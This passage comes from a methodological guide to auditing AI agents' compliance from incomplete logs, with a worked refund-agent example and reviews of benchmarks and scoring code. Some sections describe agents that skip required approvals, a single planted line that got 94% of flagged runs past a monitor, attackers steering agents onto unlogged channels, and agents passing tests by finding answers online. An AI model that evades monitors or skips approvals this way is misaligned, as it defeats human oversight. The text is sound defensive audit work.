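The third check compares the record with a source that the agent's logger did not write, such as the approval system's database or the payment provider's ledger. If the step is missing there too, the auditor has to ask whether that source would have recorded it. A missing entry in the approval database means that nobody approved if a supervisor's decision takes effect only once it is entered there, but it means very little if supervisors sometimes approve by phone. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) allows for missing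 information by treating each fact in a log as true, false or unknown. An auditor at one site, for instance, may have no information about who held which role.

The agent should not be able to write to the second source. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends that the software around the model create the records and store them where the agent cannot modify them, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

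Finally, the auditor checks whether the agent could have taken the step. For the refund agent, the auditor confirms that it had access to the approval tool, the tool was working and a supervisor was on duty. In week 1, the auditor counted 18 violations among the 900 runs in the first row because the log covered every channel through which a supervisor could approve. The 30 runs with gaps stayed undecided after all four checks.

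### What a hash chain proves

Some logging software protects its records with a hash chain. A hash function H turns any piece of data into a short code, and even a small change to the data produces a different code. The logger computes a code for each record from the record itself and the code before it:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone later edits record 43, its code changes, and so does every code after it. Deleting a record from the middle also breaks the chain. Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and digitally signed, which lets an outsider verify the log without trusting the system that produced it. Signing need not slow an agent down much. Aegis, a gate built by members of the same group, checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, chained records. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds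 per call.

A chain protects only the events that the logger received. If an approval never reached the logger, the logger computed no code for it, and the chain is still valid. *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*, a post by the developer of the open-source recorder AgentTrace, lists some ordinary ways this can happen. The recorder may start after the session does, a process launched by the agent may run outside the recorder's reach, or a network request may bypass the proxy that logs requests. The post recommends reporting integrity and coverage separately, so that a reader knows whether anyone altered the captured events and which kinds of event the recorder could not capture. It would also label each important fact as observed, inferred, missing, truncated, redacted, reconstructed or unknown. These labels would show whether "test suite passed" means that the recorder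 captured the test's exit code or only that the agent said the tests passed.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by steering the agent onto a channel that the logger does not cover. Shah and Kathrotia list this as an open problem in their design, which uses signed hash chains to detect tampering and deletion. They also assume that nobody who runs the system rewrites the stored records. An auditor often can't assume this about the company under audit. The company could alter a record and recompute every later hash. One remedy is for the company to send the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals.

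### Aligning the record with the procedure

Process mining, which uses event logs to study how organisations work, has a systematic method for comparing a record with a procedure, called conformance checking. One common form, alignment, pairs the steps in the record with the steps in the procedure. Where both have the same step, the pair is a match. An event that the procedure does not call for at that point is a "move in the log only", and a required step that the record lacks is a "move in the model only", where "model" means the written procedure, not a language model. The steps can be paired in many ways, so the software gives each mismatch a penalty and chooses the pairing with the lowest total.

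In this invented run, the customer has asked for a refund of $180.

| Event and time | Record | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 09:00:02 | Read the message | Read the message | Match |
| 42, 09:00:05 | Look up the order | Look up the order | Match |
| 43, 09:00:09 | Ask for approval | Ask for approval | Match |
| | | Receive approval | Model only |
| 45, 09:06:40 | Pay $180 | Pay the refund | Match |
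| 46, 09:06:44 | Pay $180 | | Log only |
| 47, 09:06:49 | Write to the customer | Write to the customer | Match |

The alignment shows two mismatches but not their causes. In the case of the missing approval, event 44 is absent, and six and a half minutes passed between the request and the payment. Both facts fit an approval that the logger lost, but they also fit a refusal from the supervisor or a reminder that the agent sent while it waited.

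The approval system's database can show whether the agent skipped the step. If it contains an approval for this order and this amount at 09:06:31, the agent complied and the step went unrecorded. An approval for $120 would not cover the $180 payment. If the database contains a refusal, the agent broke the rule. If it contains the request but no answer, and no answer can take effect without an entry, the agent stopped waiting and paid without approval. If the approval system received the request but crashed before anyone could answer, the agent had no way to get approval, but the payment was still a violation.

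The log-only move is a second call to the payment tool. If the payment provider's ledger shows that the first call timed out and the provider rejected the second as a duplicate, the customer received $180 once. If the ledger shows two payments, the shop has lost $180 and the second payment needs its own approval. Other software can also create log-only moves, for example when an evaluation program writes the grader's actions into the agent's record.

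A step taken out of order can produce two mismatches. If the supervisor approved the refund at 09:10, after the payment, the alignment would show a missing approval before the payment and an extra one after it. An auditor who counted mismatches would count the agent's one fault twice.

A fixed sequence suits the refund procedure, but many agents can reach the same result by different routes. Elkoussy and Perez build on DECLARE, a process-mining framework that states separate rules, such as "approval before payment", and allows any sequence that obeys them all. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) uses abduction, which means reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. In the refund run, the record would fit the procedure if event 44 was an approval. This shows only that the run may have complied, so the auditor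 still needs evidence from the approval database.

### "Unknown" as a verdict

Software that can only return "complied" or "violated" will give the wrong verdict on some incomplete records. Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks a program's live or recorded behaviour against formal rules, adds a third verdict to avoid this.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define the three verdicts by considering every way a run could continue. (LTL is linear temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events.) The verdict is true if every continuation would satisfy the rule, false if none would, and inconclusive otherwise. Suppose the rule is that the refund agent must not pay before it has approval, and the run has a single payment. After the agent looks up the order, the verdict is inconclusive. If the agent then pays, the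 verdict becomes false, and nothing later can change it. If the approval arrives first, the verdict becomes true.

A monitor built this way reports a violation at the earliest event that makes it certain. Rules about what must eventually happen, such as "The agent must answer every customer", are harder to check because the answer may still come while the run continues. Elkoussy and Perez therefore check these rules only after the run has ended.

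In this scheme the uncertainty is about the future, because the monitor has a complete record of events so far. An auditor is in the same position with a run that crashed, as long as the log is accurate up to the crash. A gap in the middle of a run creates uncertainty about the past. *Monitoring Compliance Policies over Incomplete and Disagreeing Logs* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2013) addresses this case. As Taleb and colleagues describe the approach, each possible event at each point in time is true, false or unknown, and the monitor carries the unknowns through to its verdict.

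The refund rule is equivalent to "the agent did not pay, or it had approval first". An "or" statement is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown. For a refund above $100, this gives the following verdicts.

| | Approved first | Not approved first | Approval unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | Complied | Violated | Unknown |
| Did not pay | Complied | Complied | Complied |
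| Payment unknown | Complied | Unknown | Unknown |

An auditor can therefore sometimes judge a run despite a gap in its log. If the payment provider's ledger shows no payment, the run complied with this rule, whatever is missing from the log. One search of the ledger can settle many runs, which is a good reason to consult it first.

Taleb and colleagues replace each uncertain event with the set of events that it could have been. Their monitor then considers every possible version of the run and reports all the verdicts that result, together with the share of versions behind each one:

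share of verdict v = (versions with verdict v) / (all versions)

Suppose event 44 could have been an approval, a refusal or a reminder. One version complies with the rule and two violate it, so the shares are 1/3 and 2/3. Taleb and colleagues suggest using the shares as an indication of likelihood, but an auditor should be careful with them because they ignore how often each version occurs. If the auditor listed email and chat reminders separately, the share for "complied" would fall to 1/4, although nothing about the run had changed. The set of possible verdicts is more reliable because it shows whether the missing event could affect the result.

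Events must also be labelled before the monitor can check them. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), a language model labels what happened at each step, for example "customer greeted" or "payment made", and a program checks the order of the labels against the rule. On rules about sequences of events, small models used this way matched or outperformed leading models that judged the whole record by themselves. These judges became less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. Auditors with long records therefore have good reason to let a program check the order, though a labelling error can still make a recorded step look absent.

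### What public datasets record

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* used an existing monitor, MonPoly, to check for approvals in published records that contain almost none. It compared the results with each dataset's own labels and ran no agents itself. AgentDojo contains tests in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. STAC contains 483 chains of individually harmless calls that end in a harmful one. R-Judge contains 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

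The study wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or operating a device. For a deletion, the rule is

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

In words, whenever the agent takes a destructive action a, someone must already have approved a.

The rules flagged 347 of the 483 STAC chains (71.8%) and 1,354 of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 benign AgentDojo runs (29.3%, 95% interval 22.0% to 37.8%). They did much worse on R-Judge, flagging 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones, because most of the harm there is in the content of the text rather than the sequence of actions.

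AgentDojo doesn't record approvals, so every risky action in it appears unapproved, and a rule against payments without approval flags every payment. The rules were therefore barely testing for approval, even though the attack figures look respectable. A list of keywords would have flagged the same runs. The monitoring software did not cause this, since three other checkers, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 STAC chains.

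The paper then explains why the approvals are missing. None of AgentDojo's 6,899 GPT-4o runs could contain one. An approval has to come after the agent proposes an action, but each run has only one user message, which sets the task at the start. There is also no tool among the 68 that can be used to approve an action. Applied to AgentDojo, the refund shop's rule would count every payment above $100 as a violation, and the resulting rate would not show whether GPT-4o respects approvals.

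STAC gives users more chances to approve, averaging 2.6 user messages per chain. A search of tool names found approvals in 6 chains. A loose keyword search of the users' messages found approval language in 70 chains, and a stricter one found it in 39. But only 3 chains (0.6%) had an approval before the harmful step. The attacks work by not going back to the user before that step.

In τ-bench, agents must ask before changing anything, and users send about seven messages per trajectory. The study found 1,039 confirmations, which come from 52.5% of the 1,980 trajectories, and each one answered a message in which the agent had made no tool call. Agents made a change in only 88.7% of the trajectories, or about 1,756, and the rest needed no confirmation, so the 52.5% isn't a compliance rate. That leaves roughly 700 trajectories in which the agent changed something and the search found no permission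 beforehand. Some of those agents may have skipped the question, while in other cases the user may have agreed in words that the search did not recognise.

The auditor's script can make a recorded step look absent, or an absent step look recorded. The study's list of approval words included "ack", which also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. The study also counted some read-only tools as approvals or payments. After corrections, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and the share of benign runs flagged fell from 31.7% to 29.3%. An auditor can catch such errors by reading a sample of the runs in which the script reports a missing step.

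Most of these records come from GPT-4o and other models that developers have since replaced. The census describes how the datasets' creators set up and recorded their tests and does not show how often current agents skip approvals.

The study also measured what each extra piece of information adds, using AgentDojo's banking tasks and a rule about payments.

| What the record contains | What the rule can test | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
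|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Whether the agent made a payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Also the recipient | Whether the recipient appeared in earlier account data | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Also a trusted source for the recipient | Whether a genuine lookup returned the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Also approvals | Whether someone approved the payment | No result: no approvals in 1,545 runs | No result |
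| Also times and states | Whether the approval was recent enough | No result: no timestamps | No result |

Recording the recipient nearly halves the false alarms, though the benign figures come from only 25 runs. The more specific rule removed 75 false alarms and added none across 700 benign banking runs from all the models in AgentDojo.

The second and third rows differ only when someone attacks the monitor. The simpler rule accepts any recipient that appears in what looks like an account entry, which an attacker can fake. With a single planted line, it passed 94% of the banking runs it would otherwise have flagged, and 99% in a similar test with email recipients. When the rule accepted only values returned by a lookup the agent had actually made, planted lines got no runs past it, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. An attacker who can compromise the lookup tool could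 still get through. The refund auditor faces the same problem with approvals, because a customer's email may contain the words "approved by supervisor", so it should count only entries that came from the approval system.

The paper proposes that future datasets record twelve fields for each event:

- timestamp, actor, tool and action
- object, recipient and source
- approval ID and session ID
- state before, state after and trust domain (how far to trust the part of the system that supplied the information)

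Existing datasets generally record the tool and the action, and some also identify the object or recipient. All three lack timestamps, approval IDs, session IDs, states and trust domains. The software that runs the tests has all twelve fields at the moment of each tool call, so recording them would take little extra work. An event number would be a useful thirteenth field, because without one an auditor can't easily tell when the log has dropped an event that changed nothing, such as an approval. Recording the approval ID won't help if the test gives nobody a chance to approve, since the field would always be blank.

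### Recovering what a damaged log has lost

Some information can survive the loss of identifiers or steps if the developer prepared for it. Nian and colleagues tested implicit execution tracing, which uses a secret key to make slight statistical changes to the words each agent chooses. An auditor with the key can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a text, even without names or turn boundaries.

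In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. The order of contributions it recovered had a similarity of 0.91 to 0.95 to the true order. In a harsher test that stripped all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the alternatives. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the result may be of little practical use if the measure is plain accuracy. The method's developers wrote the paper themselves, and they say the method can neither check whether agents followed a policy nor repair altered records.

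*AgentMark* hides an identifier in the agent's decisions instead of its words. At each step the agent lists its possible next actions with a probability for each, and a secret key guides the choice among them without changing those probabilities. Each choice carries a small amount of information about the identifier, and Huang and colleagues spread that information so that an auditor can combine whatever steps survive. If the identifier has L bits and the surviving steps carry r bits, where r is at least L, the chance of recovering it is at least

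1 − 2^−(r − L)

An auditor has at least a 94% chance of recovering an 8-bit identifier from 12 surviving bits, and at least a 99% chance from 15. On ToolBench, a set of tool-using tasks, a run carried only 4.9 bits on average, so an auditor would need about three complete runs to collect 15 bits, or about six if half the steps were missing. To test single damaged runs, Huang and colleagues selected 25 long runs from which they could recover the identifier when nothing was missing. The method also needs the agent's original observations. When a language model reworded them without changing their meaning, only 17% of the steps yielded the right bits.

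Implicit execution tracing can suggest which agent wrote a message, and *AgentMark* can show whose agent produced a run, which may help when several companies deny responsibility. Neither method can recover a missing approval or the content of event 44.

Taleb and colleagues note that other researchers have proposed training a statistical model on a program's usual behaviour and using it to fill in missing events. This may help an engineer keep a monitor working, but it is risky in an audit. If supervisors approved nearly all earlier refunds before the agent paid them, the model will probably fill a gap before a payment with an approval, even in runs where the agent skipped that step. Auditors should label such an approval "reconstructed" and leave the verdict on the run as "unknown".

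## Runs left out of evaluation scores

After identifying what is missing from each record, the auditor has to decide which runs to count. The 18 known violations in the refund agent's first week are 2.0% of the 900 runs in the table's first row, 1.9% of the 940 runs with full records and 1.8% of all 1,000. These rates are close because only 60 records are damaged. With more damage they can differ widely, and the runs that disappear are often the ones that went wrong. Leaving those runs out can cause survivorship bias, the error of studying only cases that passed a filter related to the outcome.

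### Wald's missing aircraft

The best-known example comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, officers mapped the bullet holes on returning bombers and wanted to put armour where the holes were densest. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the places without holes, because planes hit there had not come back. The American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* finds a germ of truth in this story but very little evidence for its best parts. Wald did work on aircraft damage at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, but the group's main memoir contains little about it.

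The firmest evidence is a set of Wald's memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980). Mangel and Samaniego's 1984 article on Wald, which the essay *Gone with the Planes* (2022) cites, is also based on these memoranda. They set out a method for calculating how likely a hit was to bring down a plane, although only the surviving planes could be inspected. Wald knew how many planes had gone into combat and how many had returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on.

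In an invented example, 100 planes take off. Fifty return without a hit, 30 with one hit, and 8 with two. The other 12 do not return. Someone who examined only the 38 planes that returned with hits would conclude that hits are harmless, since all 38 flew home.

To do better, assume that only hits bring planes down, that no plane takes more than two, and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability q. The 12 lost planes must then have been hit, so 50 planes took at least one hit and 50q of them survived it. Thirty of those flew home without further damage, so 50q − 30 took a second hit, and 8 survived that one too:

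q(50q − 30) = 8

The solution is q = 0.8, so each hit has a 20% chance of bringing down a plane. For any number of hits, if N planes took off and Aᵢ returned with i hits, the same reasoning gives

A₁/q + A₂/q² + A₃/q³ + … = N − A₀

The answer depends on the assumption that all hits are equally dangerous. Without that assumption, the same counts would fit either a first hit that downs 24% of planes and a harmless second one, or a harmless first hit and a second that downs 60%. *Gone with the Planes* treats this as partial identification, in which the data narrow the answer to a range but cannot settle it. The legend's advice about armour needs still more information. Returning planes might have few holes in their engines because engine hits are deadly, or because gunners seldom hit engines.

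Wald could attempt the calculation only because he knew how many planes had taken off. Some logging software records a run only when it ends, so the auditor can't tell from the logs how many runs started. The auditor then needs a list of started runs from another source, such as the queue that sends customers' requests to the refund agent.

### How scoring code treats failed runs

Masters and colleagues looked for this problem in the software that calculates agents' scores. They examined 50 actively maintained code repositories, including benchmarks, evaluation libraries and training software, as they stood in April 2026. In each one, they traced what the code does when a run crashes, a judge fails or an output is unreadable.

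None of the 50 repositories reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. Of the 51 entries (one repository handles failures in two ways and appears twice), 31 dropped failures with no visible counter and 11 absorbed them into the score. The other 9 logged failures somewhere, but not beside the score.

Masters and colleagues chose the repositories by category, not at random, so the audit doesn't give a rate for all agent software. They also read code, so they would miss any failures that researchers report by hand in their papers. Dropping and absorbing failures are harder to separate than the counts suggest. SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software projects, is among the 11 that absorb failures. Its code counts a run as a failure if the container (the isolated environment for the test) times out, but it leaves out a run whose patch is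 empty.

Several of the repositories show survivorship bias because they leave out runs that hit errors. When a task causes an error, WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, logs it, moves on to the next task and averages only over the tasks that produced a score. AgentBench calculates accuracy only over runs without an error. The benchmark program for the coding assistant aider instead counts crashed runs as failures, but doesn't show how many there were. Some training software discards all the earlier steps in a run if one tool call fails late in it.

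The same event can therefore produce different scores. Masters and colleagues describe how four programs handle a container timeout in the middle of a SWE-bench test. The official code counts the task as a failure and keeps it in the total of N tasks. SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent leave the task out of the submission, so the score covers N − 1 tasks. The fourth program retries the task and may record a success.

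They also measured the effect on a published comparison. SWE-agent and Agentless are two scaffolds that had both submitted results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, using the same version of GPT-4o. SWE-agent had no patch for 50 of the tasks and Agentless had none for 4. Agentless led by 15.6 percentage points when missing patches counted as failures and by 13.3 when only submitted patches counted. Totals of 116 and 194 solved tasks reproduce both gaps:

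| Rule | SWE-agent | Agentless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing patches count as failures | 116/500 = 23.2% | 194/500 = 38.8% | 15.6 points |
| Only submitted patches count | 116/450 = 25.8% | 194/496 = 39.1% | 13.3 points |

The better rule depends on why the patches are missing. SWE-agent's code removes runs from its submission if they exit early or reach their cost limit. If that explains the 50 missing patches, they should count as failures, since a customer with the same budget would also have received no patch. If a server outage destroyed them, leaving them out would be fairer because the scaffold did not cause the outage, provided that the outage did not mainly affect hard tasks. The evaluator should also compare the scaffolds on the tasks for which both submitted a patch.

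Interrupted runs are seldom typical, because runs that go badly tend to be long. Masters and colleagues reanalysed MAESTRO, a public collection of runs by teams of agents. The median failed run had 48 spans and used 78,523 tokens, compared with 10 spans and 11,586 tokens for the median successful run. Whether or not length causes failure, a limit on time, tokens or cost will interrupt failing runs more often than successful ones, and an evaluator who drops the interrupted runs will overstate the success rate.

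### Ungraded runs stored as failures

Keeping every run in the denominator can cause the opposite error. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found a large error of this kind on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which also publishes its agents' logs. HAL tests agents on the airline tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. It ran nine models under two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, written for this benchmark, and Generalist, meant for many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks (of 50) that required the agent to read or change the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could reasonably have concluded that a general-purpose scaffold makes agents much less accurate.

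The gap came from how the runs ended. τ-bench grades a run only when the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Generalist often finished its work, sent the customer one last message and exited. The customer usually sent no stop signal in reply, so the grader never ran and HAL stored a score of zero. The grader scored 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but 51% of Generalist's. The ungraded runs ended after a median of nine actions, so they had not hit a limit.

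Liu graded the left-out runs without rerunning any agent, by replaying each agent's recorded actions in the benchmark's environment and applying the benchmark's own scoring rule. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, while Tool-Calling's barely changed, so the two agents, previously 13 points apart, tied.

The tie is an average over models that differ a good deal:

| Model | Tool-Calling, regraded | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all runs graded |
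|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models, compared with eight before. The order reversed only for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model has one or two runs per task, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

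The benchmark's leniency accounts for part of the gain. Most of the improvement came from tasks that only require the agent to look something up. τ-bench passes any run of these tasks that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent did very little. On tasks that require a change to the database, where doing nothing fails, Generalist's score rose from 0.28 to 0.33. In all 23 newly passed runs on those tasks, the agent had made the required change, but HAL had recorded the run as a failure.

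HAL's maintainers reproduced the finding within five weeks. The leaderboard now marks the Generalist scores as a lower bound that is not directly comparable with the Tool-Calling scores, but the archived scores are unchanged.

Counting missing results as zero can make an agent look worse or better, depending on what zero means. On HAL, zero means that the agent failed the task, so missing grades made it look worse, but in an audit of rule-keeping, zero usually means that the agent did not break the rule, so missing verdicts make it look better. The refund agent's 1.8% figure comes from counting all 60 damaged records as clean. Liu recommends that leaderboards print the share of runs that reached the grader beside each score. If readers had seen "Accuracy 0.30, 51% graded", they would have had reason not to rely on the comparison.

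### The grader's actions in the agent's record

HAL's archive also attributes some actions to agents that never took them. To check whether the agent left the database in the right state, τ-bench's grader resets it and carries out the correct solution in the same environment. The environment records the agent's and the grader's actions in one list, and HAL saved the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu compared these lists with the tool calls in the raw model outputs and found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but the list showed the complete correct solution.

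Cutting off the end of each list would not remove all of these actions. When Generalist transferred a customer to a human, the grader ran immediately, and the scaffold added its closing message after the grader's actions. In the first count, Liu checked only the ends of the lists and missed 73 such runs.

Records like these could mislead an audit of whether an agent followed its rules. If the refund shop tested its agent in the same way, the grader's solution would include an approval followed by a payment. A script that searched the record for an approval might find the grader's approval and clear an agent that had skipped the step. Each entry should therefore name the program or person that produced it, and the grader should work in a separate environment.

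### When it is sound to drop incomplete runs

In statistics, complete-case analysis means dropping every incomplete record and studying the rest. Dubois and colleagues include it as a step in preparing logs. In their cybersecurity example, a single line of code keeps only the transcripts marked "complete", leaving 1,247 from four models. They also checked that each combination of model and test had the same number of samples. They add that whether to exclude, fill in or keep incomplete data depends on the goal of the analysis.

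Removing incomplete runs is reasonable for the goal of building a scanner that recognises refusals, because the scanner can learn from complete transcripts what a refusal looks like. The filtered data are less suitable for estimating how often agents refuse. If an agent stops responding after it declines a step, the software may mark the run as incomplete, and the filter then removes the refusal. Equal sample counts don't rule this out, because two models can each lose ten runs for different reasons.

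An audit of rule-keeping can drop incomplete runs and still get the right violation rate if runs are lost completely at random (MCAR). A power cut that stops every run on a server comes fairly close, although it interrupts long runs more often than short ones. If the losses depend only on recorded facts (MAR), the auditor can correct for them by reweighting the complete runs. If violations themselves cause crashes (MNAR), the violation rate among complete runs is too low.

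The filter can also discard violations that are already certain, because an unapproved payment remains a violation even if the run crashes later. The auditor should therefore check incomplete runs for violations before excluding any. Keeping only the incomplete runs that show a violation would be just as wrong, because leaving out the crashed runs in which the agent behaved well raises the violation rate.

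An auditor looking for particular incidents has even less reason to filter out runs with incomplete logs, because a single recorded payment to a fraudster matters even if the log stops before the run ends.

### Infrastructure errors

Evaluators are most inclined to drop a run when the infrastructure failed and the agent does not seem to be at fault. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tests how safe it is to drop such runs. The company had noticed that its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, did not match the public leaderboard. According to a summary in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, about 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors unrelated to the model's ability.

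Anthropic then ran the same model, scaffold and tasks under six computing resource settings. Under the strictest setting, 5.8% of runs ended in an infrastructure error. The rate fell to 2.1% with three times the resources and 0.5% with no cap. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting, a larger difference than the gap between many adjacent leaderboard entries.

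The most useful comparison for an auditor is between the strictest setting and the one with three times the resources. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but the score changed by no more than chance could explain, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Dropping those crashed runs as "not the agent's fault" would have removed mostly failures and raised the score.

Across the whole range, the score rose by 6 points while errors fell by only 5.3, so avoided crashes could not account for the full gain even if every one had become a success. The difference could be due to chance, but the extra resources probably also helped runs that would not have crashed, perhaps because some solutions need a lot of memory. An agent that chooses such a solution under a tight limit has helped to cause its own crash, so an "out of memory" error alone does not prove that the infrastructure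 was to blame.

A better remedy is to prevent the errors. Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to set resources for version 4.0 and gave every task an eight-hour limit. Leading models now rarely or never run out of time, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or outputs that exceed a token limit. The developers also removed eight tasks, two of them because models refused them. Removing refused tasks makes sense in a test of ability, but it would bias a test of willingness to do harm, where those tasks are among the most informative.

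Some failures come from the task itself. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but left the ranking almost unchanged. Errors that affect all agents alike may therefore make each agent look less capable than it is but do little harm to the ranking. HAL's error distorted comparisons more because it almost exclusively affected one of the two scaffolds.

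In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published the results of a cyber test in which one run was interrupted. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. The models attacked it with their safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem halted the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

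Readers who know about the halted run can calculate the score as either 11 out of 11 or 11 out of 12. The choice hardly matters here, because the control model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every run. If the results were closer, it would matter much more whether the fault was really "unrelated" to the test. An agent attacking a network can bring down the machines it runs on, so the evaluator should show that the fault began outside the test, for instance by finding that it also stopped other work on the same servers.

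METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses the term "spurious failures" for failures caused by something other than the model's ability. Dubois and colleagues group these with missing tools and faulty test environments. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks. But an evaluator who investigates only failures will correct only the errors that lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues also describe agents that passed cybersecurity tests by finding the answers in online blogs, so a search for invalid runs should cover passes as thoroughly as failures.

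### Rules for excluding, rerunning and keeping runs

Anyone who has seen the scores can find a plausible reason to drop an unwanted run. The auditor should therefore write the rules for excluding runs before seeing any scores, as ICH advises for intercurrent events in drug trials, and apply them to every version of the agent. The following rules would suit most audits of whether an agent follows its rules.

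| What happened | In a test | In live use |
|---|---|---|
| The run failed before the agent received the task | Rerun it | Exclude it and report the number |
| An outside fault stopped the run, and evidence shows that the agent did not cause it | Check for a violation, then rerun it once and keep both records | Keep it, as "unknown" if the record cannot settle the verdict |
| The agent reached a stated limit on time, cost or memory | Keep it and judge what the record shows | The same |
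| The agent refused | Keep it and count the refusal | The same |
| The run finished but the grader never ran | Grade it from the record | The same |
| The record shows a violation and then breaks off | Keep it as a violation | The same |
| Nobody can establish the cause | Keep it, as "unknown" if the record cannot settle the verdict | The same |

In a test of ability, the run in the third row would instead count as a failure if the limit is part of what the test measures. If the limit only reflects the test's budget, the evaluator should raise it for all agents and rerun the whole test.

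Reruns can make an agent look better than it is. An agent that succeeds half the time will score 75% if the evaluator gives every failed run a second attempt and counts the better result. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of runs will appear to break it in 1% if the auditor reruns each violation and records only the second result. The decision to rerun must therefore depend on what interrupted the run, never on its result.

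Even a rule for excluding runs that ignores their results can bias the score if some kinds of run crash more often. Suppose that on each attempt an agent takes a short route or a long one with equal probability. It commits a violation in 12% of long runs and never in short ones, so the true violation rate is 6%. If half the long runs crash, then out of 100 runs, 50 short and 25 long ones finish, with 3 violations among them. The rate in completed runs is 3 in 75, or 4%. Rerunning every crashed run until it finishes fills in the missing results but still gives 4%, because the agent may take the short route next time and the long route is still more likely to crash. The auditor should therefore keep the original records and report how often each version of the agent crashed.

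Rerunning an agent can't establish what it did in live use. A shop could give its refund agent the same request again in a test environment, and the agent might ask for approval this time. That would be evidence about how the agent tends to behave, but it would not show whether the agent had approval when it paid the real customer.

Regrading runs takes fewer resources than repeating them, but the regrading also needs to be checked. Liu examined a regrading command for τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, that recognised one type of test by matching a single agent name. Four files used a similar name, so the command rebuilt their environment without the simulated user's tools. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the command reported no error in the result. An auditor can catch this kind of fault by first regrading runs that already have trusted verdicts. When Liu reran the grader on HAL's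 1,951 graded records, it reproduced every recorded score.

The rules should also cover changes to the test itself. Terminal-Bench's version numbers are a simple model. If the developers change the tasks, tools or resources, evaluators must rerun the agents. If the developers change only the grading, evaluators can regrade the existing runs, and if they change only the documentation, the old results remain valid.

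Whoever assigns a cause to each interrupted run should see the error messages and server logs but not the verdict or the agent's version. If the rules don't cover a kind of failure, the same person can add a rule before learning how it would affect the score. The auditor should then publish the exclusions. Masters and colleagues propose a "drops manifest" for this, a file that lists which records and fields an analysis used, which filters it applied and what it left out.

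Under these rules, the refund auditor excludes none of the 1,000 runs in week 1. The 30 crashes might have had an outside cause, but nobody has shown that they did, and the shop cannot rerun real customers' requests. All 60 damaged runs stay on the list with the verdict "unknown".

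## When the judge or monitor gives no verdict

A run with a complete record can still get no verdict. In week 1 the refund agent left 900 full records, counted in the first row of the auditor's table. Suppose the auditor gives all 900 to a language-model judge, which returns verdicts on 864 and finds 15 violations. The judge failed on the other 36, although nothing is wrong with their records. These failures may depend on what happened in the runs. A customer's threats could make the judge refuse to read a record, and a long dispute could make it time out.

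### How each failure shows in the data

| Failure | What the auditor finds | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A stop code for declined content, usually with an empty reply | Another judge |
| Malformed output | A finished reply that the parser cannot turn into a verdict | A better parser or answer form |
| Empty but valid output | A reply in the right format with blank fields | A check for blanks, then a retry |
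| Truncation | A reply that breaks off at the output limit | A higher limit |
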